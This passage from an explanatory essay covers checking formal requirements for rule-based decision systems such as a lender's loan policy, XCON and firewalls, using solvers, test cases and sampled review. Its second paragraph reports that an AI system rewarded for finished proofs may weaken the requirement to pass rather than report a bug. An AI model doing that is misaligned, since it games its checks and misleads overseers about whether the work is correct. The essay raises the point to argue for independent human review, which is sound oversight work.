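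People can look for such mistakes by testing the requirement on example cases. The lender could collect decisions that staff agree are wrong and check that the requirement rules them out. Wrong decisions are more useful tests than acceptable ones, because people who approved faulty formulas in the capture-the-flag experiments could often draw routes that satisfied those formulas. The lender could also ask the solver for any steady earner without a job. The solver would find none, which would show that the requirement is empty. Finally, the lender could insert a deliberate mistake into the policy and check whether the policy then fails the requirement.

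Requirements need independent review because an AI system rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the requirement instead of reporting a bug, as Tolmach and Klaus point out. The same system should not have final approval of both the requirement and the proof. Using a second AI system as the reviewer is not enough, because language models missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in one study they cite. Two reviewers who each miss a quarter would together miss one in sixteen if their mistakes were unrelated, but more if they tend to misread logic in the same ways. People share many such misreadings, and language models may as well. Having two people write the requirement separately, then using a solver to search for a case on which their versions differ, may work better. The two can then discuss a particular applicant instead of comparing formulas.

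Rule systems are easier than ordinary software to translate reliably into logic. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a language model may misread a program when translating it into logic. In one benchmark, such translations scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real code. The lender's rules are already close to logic, so a fixed procedure can translate them the same way every time. People can then run the original rules and the translation on the same generated cases to catch mistakes in the procedure.

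### One decision or every decision

Some oversight requires explaining a single decision, not proving something about every input. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan needs the rule that applied and the facts that triggered it. In a decision tree, one short path shows both. In a long rule list, the computer can record which rule applied, but a person who wants to confirm the record still has to read the earlier rules.

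Some systems don't have short paths. Neumann reprints part of a record of XCON processing one order, in which one major stage took 200 steps. XCON divided the work into subtasks of about ten steps, so an engineer with a question about a power supply could look at the steps that assigned it. To confirm the complete configuration, the engineer would have had to follow every step.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can miss rare mistakes. If a lender reviews 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one decision in 1,000 is wrong, provided that the reviewers recognise every mistake. That may be good enough for ordinary lending, but it isn't for a firewall, because an attacker deliberately looks for the one rule that lets their traffic through. A solver can search for that rule too, and can also prove that there isn't one.

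A lender can prove that nobody gets a loan larger than some limit, or that a higher income never leads to a refusal, but such proofs about all decisions don't explain a particular one. To learn what to change, an applicant still needs a path through the rules that is short enough to follow.
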